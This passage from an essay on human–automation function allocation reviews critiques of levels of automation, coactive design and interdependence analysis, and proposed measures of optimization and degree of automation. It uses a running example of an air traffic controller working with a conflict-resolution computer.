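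De Winter and Dodou's other, more damaging reply is that theories of cooperation don't tell a designer whether to automate a particular function and are hard to test against one another. The 1951 psychologists had a practical reason to study parts of a system separately, since researchers usually can't measure the safety or efficiency of the whole directly and need intermediate measures.

Lintern (2012), in *Work-focused analysis and design*, thought the critics had raised real issues but that their solutions could "cripple our discipline". According to de Winter and Dodou, he also argued that nobody who wants to work with engineers can seriously give up function allocation. The engineers who build a conflict computer have to decide whether it will transmit instructions to pilots, and if nobody discusses the question, a programmer will decide it.

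Dekker and Woods are right that automation changes the surrounding work and that a table of functions leaves out most of the change. Their conclusion goes too far, though. Deciding who does what isn't enough, but designers still have to do it, because they can't predict how a controller's job will change until they know which parts of it the computer will do.

### The Defense Science Board's criticism of levels

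In 2012 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, considered whether definitions of levels of automation could guide new designs. Its members included retired senior officers, technologists and academics. According to Bradshaw and colleagues, the task force unanimously found the definitions irrelevant to the real problems and recommended that the department abandon the debate over them.

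The task force thought people had misread Sheridan's levels as meaning that a computer receives a complete task, that a vehicle operates at one level, and that each level is a harder engineering step than the last. On a military mission, however, a drone may navigate, search for a target and manage its fuel at the same time, with a different division of work for each task, and these divisions may change during the flight.

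This is a strong objection to giving a whole vehicle one number, but not to function allocation. The task force wrote that each function can have "a different allocation scheme", which is a reason to allocate functions more carefully. The finding was also a panel's judgement, not a comparison of projects with and without levels.

Bradshaw and colleagues add that "autonomy" covers two things that can vary separately. Self-sufficiency is a machine's ability to manage without help, and self-directedness is its freedom from outside control. NASA did not fully use its early Mars rovers' ability to act alone, because the consequences of a mistake would have been so serious. A large team of engineers directed them closely instead. The opposite combination, a lot of freedom and little competence, is more dangerous.

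Even a competent machine with the right amount of freedom can be hard to work with if it doesn't show people what it is doing. Woods calls such machines "strong silent automation". Making the machine more self-sufficient doesn't solve the problem, and may make it worse, because it then does more that people can't see.

Bradshaw and colleagues are less convincing when they generalise about people and machines. They wrote that tasks needing sophisticated judgement could not shift to machines, and that machines' reasoning would remain limited in generality "for the foreseeable future". These claims resemble the human column of the Fitts list and depend just as much on the machines of their time. A better reason to design for cooperation is that people have to plan around what a machine does even if it does everything well.

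### Observability, predictability and directability

Johnson and colleagues wrote that function allocation, supervisory control and adaptive automation all rely on levels as a benchmark. Their alternative, coactive design, starts from interdependence, which means that each party's work depends on what the other does, shows or can be told. Designers then try to give the system three properties:

- Observability: each party can see the relevant parts of the other's state, and what the other knows about the task and surroundings.
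- Predictability: each can anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan around them.
- Directability: each can influence what the other does.

With the two converging airliners, for example, the controller might see that the computer has chosen a detour (observability), know that it will send the instruction in 30 seconds (predictability), and be able to make it wait or instruct a descent instead (directability). The computer may need the same things from the controller. If it can't detect that the controller has already spoken to the pilot, it may send a conflicting instruction.

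Hollnagel and Dekker describe a severe failure of the first two properties on the Boeing 737 MAX. Before the first of two fatal accidents, Boeing had not told pilots about software that could push the aircraft's nose down.

### A robot's footsteps

Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich illustrate their method, interdependence analysis, with a humanoid robot's footsteps. Imagine the robot crossing rubble while an operator watches from a distance. The analysts break the crossing into parts and ask what each part requires. They then ask whether the robot and the operator could each do it alone, how reliably, and whether the other could help. The entries in this simplified version are illustrative:

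| Part | Robot alone | Operator alone | Possible help | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sense the ground | Usually reliable | Impossible without the robot's sensors | Operator spots a bad reading | Operator sees the robot's map beside the camera picture |
| Choose footholds | Fast, sometimes wrong | Slow, usually right | Operator corrects a foothold, or robot warns that one is out of reach | Both see the planned footsteps, and the operator can move them |
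| Take the steps | Usually keeps its balance | Impossible | Operator stops the robot before a risky step | Operator knows which step comes next and can pause the robot |

The main product of the analysis is the last column, which lists features for the engineers to build. An ordinary allocation table would only show who does each task.

On the ten-level scale, a robot that plans a path and walks when the operator approves is at level 5. One interface for this robot might display "path found" and an "accept" button. Another, also at level 5, might draw all the footsteps on a picture of the rubble and let the operator drag any of them to a better place. Suppose the path takes 20 steps, the robot chooses a bad foothold 2% of the time, and errors are independent. With the plain button, the chance that every foothold is good is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. If the operator can see the footsteps, corrects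 nine out of ten bad ones, and never spoils a good one, the chance rises to 0.998²⁰, or about 96%.

The analysis also distinguishes help that a party needs from help that is only useful. The operator can't sense the ground without the robot, so a broken sensor stops the operator too. But the operator and the robot's planner can each choose footholds without the other. If the planner fails on a strange surface, the operator can place the steps manually, provided the engineers built a way to do it. A designer who had given the function to the faster performer might have left out this manual option.

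### Feigh and Pritchett's requirements

Feigh and Pritchett (2014), in *Requirements for effective function allocation*, accept much of the criticism but keep allocation as an early design decision. They don't look for the best allocation. They set out five requirements that any allocation should meet:

1. Each person or machine can perform every function it receives.
2. Each can perform its whole set of functions together, in realistic conditions.
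3. The coordination that the allocation creates is manageable.
4. The allocation fits the way the work unfolds over time.
5. Designers choose the allocation deliberately.

Giving each function to the better performer addresses only how well each task can be done. A crew might be capable of every task and still be overwhelmed when a controller changes their route, because they have to reprogram the flight computer, find new charts and answer the radio at the same time. If people get whatever the engineers couldn't automate, their tasks may also make little sense as a job, with so little in common that doing one doesn't help with the next.

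The third requirement comes from a distinction between taskwork, which the goal demands however people and machines divide it, and teamwork, which the division itself creates. Dividing taskwork equally may create more teamwork than dividing it unequally. In a simulation of arrivals at Schiphol by Ijtsma and colleagues, flight crews and the controller had to exchange the most information when they divided the taskwork about equally, because their actions had to fit together at many points. When one side did all the taskwork, it didn't need to ask the other for information.

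Timing matters because functions that seem separate can affect each other in flight. If a pilot controls the aircraft's pitch while an automatic throttle controls its speed, a change in speed also changes the pitch, which the pilot then has to correct.

Feigh and Pritchett's most important addition concerns the mismatch between authority (again in the narrow sense of carrying out a function) and responsibility. When designers consider giving a function to a machine, they often ask only whether it can carry out the function in expected conditions. When they give a function to a person, they also ask whether that person can be held responsible for it. Machines therefore have to meet a lower standard, and people usually remain responsible for what the machines do.

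Woods described the resulting double bind in 1985. Suppose the computer sends detours and the controller is responsible for them, but can't see why the computer chose each one. Investigators can blame the controller for trusting the machine too much if the controller accepts a bad detour, or too little if the controller cancels a good one and the aircraft come too close. In both cases they will report human error, although the controller had no sound basis for deciding.

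Designers can ease this problem by giving the controller the information and time to check each detour, though this requires more monitoring. They could also hold the company that supplies the computer responsible for the computer's choices. Designers could use interdependence analysis to identify what the controller needs to see, but it does not determine who should be responsible.

### Is it still function allocation?

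Interdependence analysis still allocates functions, since the rows of its table are functions and analysts have to consider who might perform each one. But they can keep several arrangements open, and they design the connections between the parties along with the division of work.

Later allocation methods have moved in the same direction. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function*, a 2024 paper on teams of people and autonomous machines, cites both Dekker and Woods's criticism and a 2019 review by Roth and colleagues. Roth and colleagues concluded that allocation is fundamentally about exploring trade-offs between alternatives. On that view, a designer would compare several complete arrangements, including the cooperation each one needs, before choosing one.

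Engineers can also write cooperation down as requirements they can check. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements from 14 sources, including aviation and space standards, into six broad categories. One covers the information that people and robots give each other, and another covers control and coordination, including deciding who does what. The categories fit 412 of 448 further requirements. The taxonomy partly answers the complaint that cooperation is too vague for engineers, and it treats allocation as one part of teamwork. It doesn't show that a robot that meets the requirements will perform better.

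There is little evidence on whether coactive design improves performance. The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, where Johnson and Bradshaw worked, used it in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for disaster-response robots. Its team came second in the 2015 finals, ahead of every other team that used the same Atlas robot. That is encouraging, but the teams also differed in their walking software, operators and amount of practice. A better test would give several design teams the same system, have only some of them use interdependence analysis, and compare how well the resulting designs handle faults that none of the designers knew about.

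Research on human–AI teams could supply more evidence, but much of it leaves out the necessary details. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) examined 252 papers and had to exclude 111 that used the phrase "human–AI team" only for the performance of a system that included people and AI, without describing the arrangement. The 53 experimental papers it analysed covered five types of team.

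They distinguished teams partly by their form of interdependence. Members may contribute separately, act in sequence, go back and forth in pairs, or all work together. A controller who approves the computer's finished detour is working in sequence, while one who adjusts the detour and gets a revised version is going back and forth. Hughes and Habli question whether findings transfer between such different teams, so an experiment on the first kind of controller may be a poor guide to designing for the second.

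## Whether the schemes show who does the optimizing

At level 3 of the ten-level scale, a computer lists four manoeuvres for the two converging airliners and the controller picks one. The controller makes the final choice, but the computer's list may have contributed more to a good result, and it isn't obvious how anyone would find out.

### What an answer has to specify

Anyone who wants to say who did the optimizing has to specify five things:

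- The criterion. Someone who steers well by safety margin can steer badly by fuel.
- The set of options. It is harder to find the best of a thousand manoeuvres than the better of two.
- A baseline, which is the result to expect without any steering. It could be a manoeuvre picked at random, or the two aircraft simply flying on.
- Each party's influence on the result, as distinct from its authority.
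- The time window. The people who wrote the software do nothing during the seven and a half minutes of the conflict, but over ten years they may do most of the steering.

Changing any of these can change the answer. For example, a computer may improve greatly on a random manoeuvre but hardly at all on what an experienced controller would have done without it.

*Defining optimization*, a page on the theory of agents, notes that no formal definition of an optimizing system is generally accepted, although people tend to feel that they know one when they see it. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (mattmacdermott, 2023) compares optimization to information, which was also a vague idea until Claude Shannon gave it a unit, the bit. One proposed measure of optimization also uses bits.

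### Measuring a result in bits

The proposal comes from Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Rank all the possible outcomes by the criterion, count the ones at least as good as the outcome reached, and divide by the total number. This gives the chance that a random pick would have done as well. The score is minus the base-2 logarithm of that chance:

bits = −log₂(options at least as good as the result ÷ all options)

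With 1,024 manoeuvres, a random pick has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being the best, so reaching the best scores 10 bits. The 512th best scores 1 bit, because half of all the manoeuvres are at least as good. Each further bit halves that share. If some outcomes are more likely than others without any optimizing, the score uses their probabilities instead of a count.

To use the formula, you have to state the criterion, the options and the baseline. The formula leaves out the time window. It also scores only the outcome, so it doesn't divide the credit between parties.

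Readers described several odd consequences in the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*. One observed that a machine for solving puzzles scores more bits if it solves the puzzle twice, though it is no better at solving puzzles. Another imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account and can then achieve more than Einstein. A third pointed out that enlarging the set of options doesn't necessarily make a problem harder. For the airliners, adding 1,024 absurd manoeuvres to the bottom of the ranking, such as sending both aircraft back to where they took off, would add one bit to the score of every sensible manoeuvre without giving anyone more work.

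The formula also uses only the ranking of the options, so the second-best manoeuvre scores 9 bits whether it wastes a litre or a tonne of fuel.

Yudkowsky accepted that nobody can calculate exact scores for most real problems and offered the measure as a standard to aim at. But the score is easy to calculate for a small invented example.

### Four manoeuvres out of 1,024

Suppose 1,024 manoeuvres would keep the two airliners apart, and everyone agrees on how to rank them. The computer cuts them to four, and the controller picks the best of the four.

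Counting bits shows how far each party narrowed the choice, but not how much of the optimizing it did. If the computer cuts 1,024 options to four and the human picks one of those, the computer contributes 8 of the 10 bits, or 80% of the narrowing. That figure would be the same even if the computer had discarded all the good manoeuvres.

To measure the parties' effects, compare shortlists of different quality, and compare a controller who picks the best manoeuvre on the list with one who picks at random. These are the average scores in bits:

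| Shortlist | Random pick from the list | Best pick from the list | Controller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top four of the 1,024 | 8.9 | 10.0 | 1.1 |
| Four at random | 1.4 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Bottom four | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A random pick averages 1.4 bits rather than zero because it sometimes lands on a good manoeuvre. With a random shortlist, the computer adds nothing to this, and the whole gain of 1.6 bits comes from the controller. With the top four, the computer has done most of the optimizing before the controller looks at the screen, so even a careless controller gets an excellent result. With the bottom four, the only useful thing the controller can do is refuse the list.

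All three systems are at level 3, so their descriptions on the scale are identical.

The comparison still doesn't give a single correct division of the credit, because each party gets more credit if it improves first. If the computer improves first, starting from a random shortlist and a random pick, it adds about 7.4 bits, and a careful controller then adds 1.1. If the controller improves first, the controller adds 1.6 bits and the computer then adds 7.0. The total is about 8.6 bits either way. (These figures come from unrounded scores.) The order makes little difference here, and the computer clearly contributes more in both cases, but if the two contributions were closer in size, the order could determine which party contributed more.

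A disagreement about the criterion would matter more. Suppose the computer ranks manoeuvres by fuel, while the controller cares about the safety margin and picks the computer's fourth choice. By the computer's criterion, that choice scores 8 bits, which is worse than the 8.9 expected from a random pick from the same four. The controller appears to have made the result worse, but may have picked the best of the four by safety margin, the criterion that matters.

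Designers could run a test like this in a simulator by sometimes replacing the computer's shortlist with a random one and measuring how much worse the results get. Good controllers would probably notice that a random list was poor and think of a manoeuvre themselves, which would also be useful to know.

### Disturbing the system

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) starts with the whole system rather than one result. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a small set of target states, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it.

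One example is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If you overwrite the guess while the program is running, it still ends up at 1.414. Similarly, if someone removes a wall at night, a team of builders puts it back the next day. But if you move a billiard ball while the balls are rolling, they come to rest somewhere else, and nothing brings them back.

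For the airliners, the target states are those in which the aircraft pass at least 5 miles apart. Suppose one computer sends a detour and then stops monitoring the flight, while another keeps checking and corrects the instruction if the wind changes. On a calm day, both may find the best manoeuvre and score 10 bits. Telling the computers apart requires disturbing the aircraft and seeing whether they still end up safely separated.

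Flint proposes three ways to describe an optimizing system. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb and how large they can be. Duality is how far you can separate the part that does the optimizing from the part that gets optimized. This is easy for a robot moving a vase but, according to Flint, impossible for a growing tree, because no part of the tree directs the growth of the rest. Retargetability is how easily a tiny change gives the system a different target, as when someone edits the location stored in the robot's memory.

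The tree is a reason to doubt that the question of which party is optimizing has an answer. Flint discusses a similar puzzle from Daniel Filan about a person who is working to make money. The person couldn't do it without a liver, but it would be absurd to say the liver is trying to get rich. Flint thinks asking which part of such a system does the optimizing is like asking whether the planet or the star is "doing the orbiting".

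Removing a part and seeing whether the system fails does not show whether that part does the optimizing. The liver does not control a person's actions, even though the person would die without it. Similarly, if someone cuts the power to the radar, the controller and the computer can no longer keep the aircraft apart, but the radar does not select the manoeuvres.

But the shortlist is much less tangled than the tree. The computer finishes its part before the controller starts, and designers can replace either one without changing the other. The comparison with the tree fits better when a controller adjusts a detour, the computer revises it, and they repeat this several times. There may then be no sensible way to attribute the detour to either one.

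### The list and the ten levels

The 1951 list compares the abilities of people and machines, but it doesn't show who uses those abilities to optimize. Someone using the list could conclude that computers are better at searching through manoeuvres and people are better at judging them. But a controller who could find the best of 1,024 manoeuvres adds nothing by accepting the first one listed. The chapter containing the list comes closer to this with its point that a machine attempts only the kinds of solution its designer planned for, though that is not one of the eleven statements.

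The ten levels describe who may act and who is told about it, and a system at a higher level can leave more of the optimizing to the human. If a level 5 system proposes manoeuvres at random, one at a time, and a controller rejects them until one of the best 16 comes up, the result scores at least 6 bits, all of them due to the controller. (This would take 64 proposals on average, which is impractical for air traffic control.) If a level 3 system always lists the top four manoeuvres and the controller picks one without looking, the computer does all the optimizing.

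A veto is harder to judge because it can matter even when no one uses it. Suppose controllers at level 6 veto nothing for a year. They may have watched closely and found nothing wrong, or they may have stopped watching. If the computer made no serious mistakes that year, the records look the same either way. The difference appears only when the computer chooses badly, so designers would have to insert a few bad manoeuvres in a simulator and count how many the controllers stop.

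A veto can also go unused because earlier vetoes changed the software. If controllers keep rejecting detours through a busy military area, the programmers may eventually remove those detours. The vetoes then stop because the software already reflects the controllers' preferences. Someone who looked only at the following month would underestimate the controllers' influence.

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* describes an existing formula that assigns responsibility to parties who could have vetoed an outcome but didn't. A party's responsibility is 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other changes needed before that party's action would have made a difference. If a single controller could have stopped a bad detour and didn't, *N* is 0 and the controller scores 1. If stopping the detour required two controllers to object and neither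 did, *N* is 1 for each and each scores 1/2, because one objection would have mattered only if the other controller had also objected.

This formula applies after the event, to one known set of actions. It doesn't show how often the controller would have recognised a bad detour in time, which a designer needs to know.

### The four stages and the people outside them

The four-stage model shows at which stages the machine is active. This improves on a single level of automation, because a person can make a decision entirely alone after a machine has largely determined it at an earlier stage.

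For example, suppose a controller always chooses the detour unless a storm is in the way, in which case the controller chooses a descent. The computer's weather display hides storms below a certain intensity. When a mild storm is in the way, the controller doesn't see it and sends the northbound airliner on the detour. The controller thought of the manoeuvre, chose it and spoke to the pilot, so the decision and action stages are fully manual. But the controller would have chosen a descent if the display had shown the storm, so whoever set the intensity threshold effectively made the choice.

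A designer would see from the profile that the first stage is highly automated and that filtering is possible. But the same profile would fit a display that hides only harmless clutter, or one with a faulty sensor that misses mild storms. The fault would have the same effect on the controller's choice as the threshold without steering the aircraft towards anything, so a party can determine a result without optimizing it.

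The software's assumptions about how good or bad each outcome is come from people who don't appear in an allocation table. Parasuraman and colleagues recognised that a machine can't select a decision without such assumptions, but their stages don't show who supplied them. Suppose the descent uses an extra 60 kg of fuel, while the detour uses an extra 20 kg and adds 40 seconds of delay. The software ranks the detour higher if it treats a second of delay as equivalent to less than 1 kg of fuel, and the descent higher if the figure is more than 1 kg. A programmer who types 1.2 instead of 0.8 changes the recommendation from the detour to the descent in every conflict of this kind for as long as the software is in use.

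In Flint's terms, the system is highly retargetable, and the programmer's number stores part of its target. A practical way to look for hidden criteria is therefore to change one number at a time and see which changes send the aircraft somewhere else. This test doesn't show who chose the number or whether they thought about it.

The programmer still hasn't found a manoeuvre for these two airliners. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, whose programmers did their optimizing once, while Deep Blue had to optimize each game separately. During a single conflict, the computer does the searching with a criterion it was given, but if we also count the years of development, the designers did a large share of the optimizing.

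Designers could partly fix this by adding two functions to the original five, "set the criterion" and "decide what the display hides". Those rows might list a programmer, an airline or a regulator. The larger table would show who set the targets, but not how much each party did to reach them.

### Moderator, generator and decider

The engineers Cummings and Bruni came closer with a taxonomy of collaboration between people and automation that divides decision-making into three roles. The moderator keeps the process moving, for instance by starting it or setting a time limit. The generator produces possible solutions, and the decider makes the final choice and can veto. Each role gets a score from 2, when the human does all of it, to −2, when the automation does all of it, with 0 for an even balance.

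The Patriot missile system scores −2, −2 and 1 in that order. It starts the process, produces a single solution and fires unless the operator vetoes within about 15 seconds. On the ten-level scale it is at level 6, but the three scores also show that the human has authority only at the end, after the automation has done the rest. Patriot has accidentally killed three NATO airmen whose aircraft the operators could not identify as friendly in the time they had.

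Cummings and Bruni's taxonomy was also the basis for comparing three interfaces for planning missile strikes, in a study with 20 US Navy personnel. In all three, the human was fully in charge of moderating and deciding. With the first interface, people matched missiles to missions mostly by hand. With the second, they could choose and rank the criteria for an automated search, then edit the results. The third gave them fewer criteria to choose from and left more of the search to the computer. Performance didn't differ significantly between the first two interfaces, but it was significantly worse with the third than with either of them.

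The result fits the idea that generating options matters even when a person always has the final say. But the third interface was also entirely graphical, while people using the other two could see the raw data, so the experiment can't show that the change in the generator role caused the drop in performance.

The second interface is the most relevant here, since the operator sets the criterion and the computer searches. Its generator score is 0, for an even balance. A system in which the human and the computer each suggest half of the options could also score 0, although the human's influence on the criterion would be quite different. Endsley and Kaber had also separated generating options from selecting one. The abstract of *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* describes the second function as selecting an "optimal" option (the quotation marks are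 in the original), but their scheme has no function for deciding what counts as optimal.

Cummings and Bruni's scores are also the same for all three shortlists. The computer is the generator and the controller is the decider whether the computer lists the best four manoeuvres, a random four or the worst four.

### Putting a number on automation

Wei, Macwan and Wieringa (1998), in *A quantitative measure for degree of automation*, gave each task a weight and calculated how much of the total weight the machine handles. Haass, Warrender and colleagues (2015), in *Toward an objective measure of automation for the electric grid*, set out the formula:

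degree of automation = Σ*tᵢwᵢ* ÷ Σ*wᵢ*

Here *wᵢ* is the weight of task *i*, and *tᵢ* is 1 if the machine does the task and 0 if a person does. This "degree" is a calculated fraction, unlike the ranking by level and stage used in the experiments on the lumberjack effect. The weights can represent a task's effect on system performance, the demands it makes, or the mental load people feel, so the same system can have three different degrees of automation.

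Suppose the five functions in the airliner example have weights of 1, 2, 3, 3 and 1. Alerting automates the first two, so it scores 3/10, or 0.3. Advising also automates listing the manoeuvres and scores 0.6, while delegating automates all five functions and scores 1. Advising scores 0.6 whether the manoeuvres it lists are the best or the worst.

In *Transition Behavior of Mental Load and Performance When Automation Level Changes*, Wei and Wieringa, from the same group, used the number to study how a failure of automation affects the people in control. Six students controlled a simulated system of 12 linked cells, some of them automatic. Partway through some sessions, the automation of several cells failed. In one session, the degree of automation fell from 0.85 to 0.17. The students' average rating of mental load rose from about 30 to 98 in the minutes after the failure, then settled at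 78. Their performance fell from 8.9 to 7.1 on a scale with a maximum of 10, then recovered to 7.8.

The students knew when the failure would come and which cells it would affect, so a real operator might well do worse. The weights also reflect which cells people control, which a simple count would miss. The load depends on this as well as on the number of cells, so a chart in TU Delft's *Cyber Ergonomics Degree of Automation* has one curve for taking over the first six cells by hand and another for the last six.

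The students' task was to bring each cell to the value the experimenters requested. In another session the degree of automation fell to zero, so the students controlled everything, but the experimenters still set the target. The measure shows who does the work of reaching a target, and it would be the same if the experimenters had requested different values.

Weights are also hard to obtain. Haass and colleagues looked through the work citing Wei and colleagues and found no calculated values for systems in use. They proposed instead to count the actions logged in electricity control rooms and divide the machines' actions by the total. In 31 days of records from a US utility, the machines' share was high and steady until a snowstorm on the ninth day, then swung between high and low as operators worked to restore power.

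Counting logged commands is quick and uses existing records. But the logs did not record how anyone selected decisions, so the count leaves out decision selection, the stage that matters most for optimization. An operator's decision about which district to reconnect first would count, at most, as one command among many.

Braun, Flad and Hohmann, in *A Continuous and Quantitative Metric for the Levels of Automation*, object that the weighted measure works only when tasks are separate and each is either automated or not. That rules out a car in which the driver and the computer both press on the brakes. Their alternative measures how much the automation reduces the human's options:

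level of automation = 1 − (options with automation ÷ options under manual control)

They estimate the amount of options from how widely the possible actions are spread and how much effort each one takes. In their example, a car approaches a stationary one. The computer first makes the accelerator harder to press, then brakes gently, and finally brakes fully whatever the driver does. The level rises from 0 to 1 as the computer intervenes. It averages about 0.56 for one version of the system and 0.64 for a version that intervenes harder and earlier.

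This is the numerical measure closest to the shortlist. If you counted only options, cutting 1,024 manoeuvres to four would give 1 − 4/1,024, or about 0.996, but the number would again be the same for all three shortlists. Braun and colleagues weigh the driver's effort, and a measure of optimization would also have to weigh how good the remaining options are.

The ResQu model comes closest to measuring each party's effect. It defines the human share as, roughly, the fraction of the total uncertainty about the outcome that remains when you know everything the automation did. The main finding is that this share is often low even when people have major functions, which strongly supports keeping influence separate from authority. The model assumes that the system's behaviour is stable over time and that analysts know the characteristics of both human and machine.

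Even a good measure of influence does not measure optimization, though. Suppose that for each of many conflicts, the computer draws a random shortlist of four from 1,024 manoeuvres whose ranking never changes. If the controller picks from the list at random, there are 10 bits of uncertainty about the manoeuvre before you see the list and 2 bits after, so the human share is 20%. If the controller always picks the best of the four, the list determines the choice, so the human share is zero. Yet the entire gain in quality comes from the controller who picks the best, since picking at random adds only unpredictability.

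### What the schemes were built for

Fitts and colleagues were planning research, and Sheridan and Verplank were studying undersea work. Nobody had asked them to divide the credit for a result, so it would be unfair to count that omission as a failure of function allocation.

The schemes are also much easier to use than a measure of optimization. A designer can read a system's level from its specification before anyone has built it. To calculate bits, the designer needs a ranking of every possible manoeuvre, and a computer that had this ranking could recommend the top one. In practice, the ranking would have to come afterwards, from simulations of what each manoeuvre would have done.

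For many purposes, it is enough to know who has authority. A controller has to know whether the computer will send the detour without permission, which the ten levels specify in one line. An accident investigator has to know who could have stopped it, and a lawyer may care more about who had the right to decide than about how many bits each party contributed.
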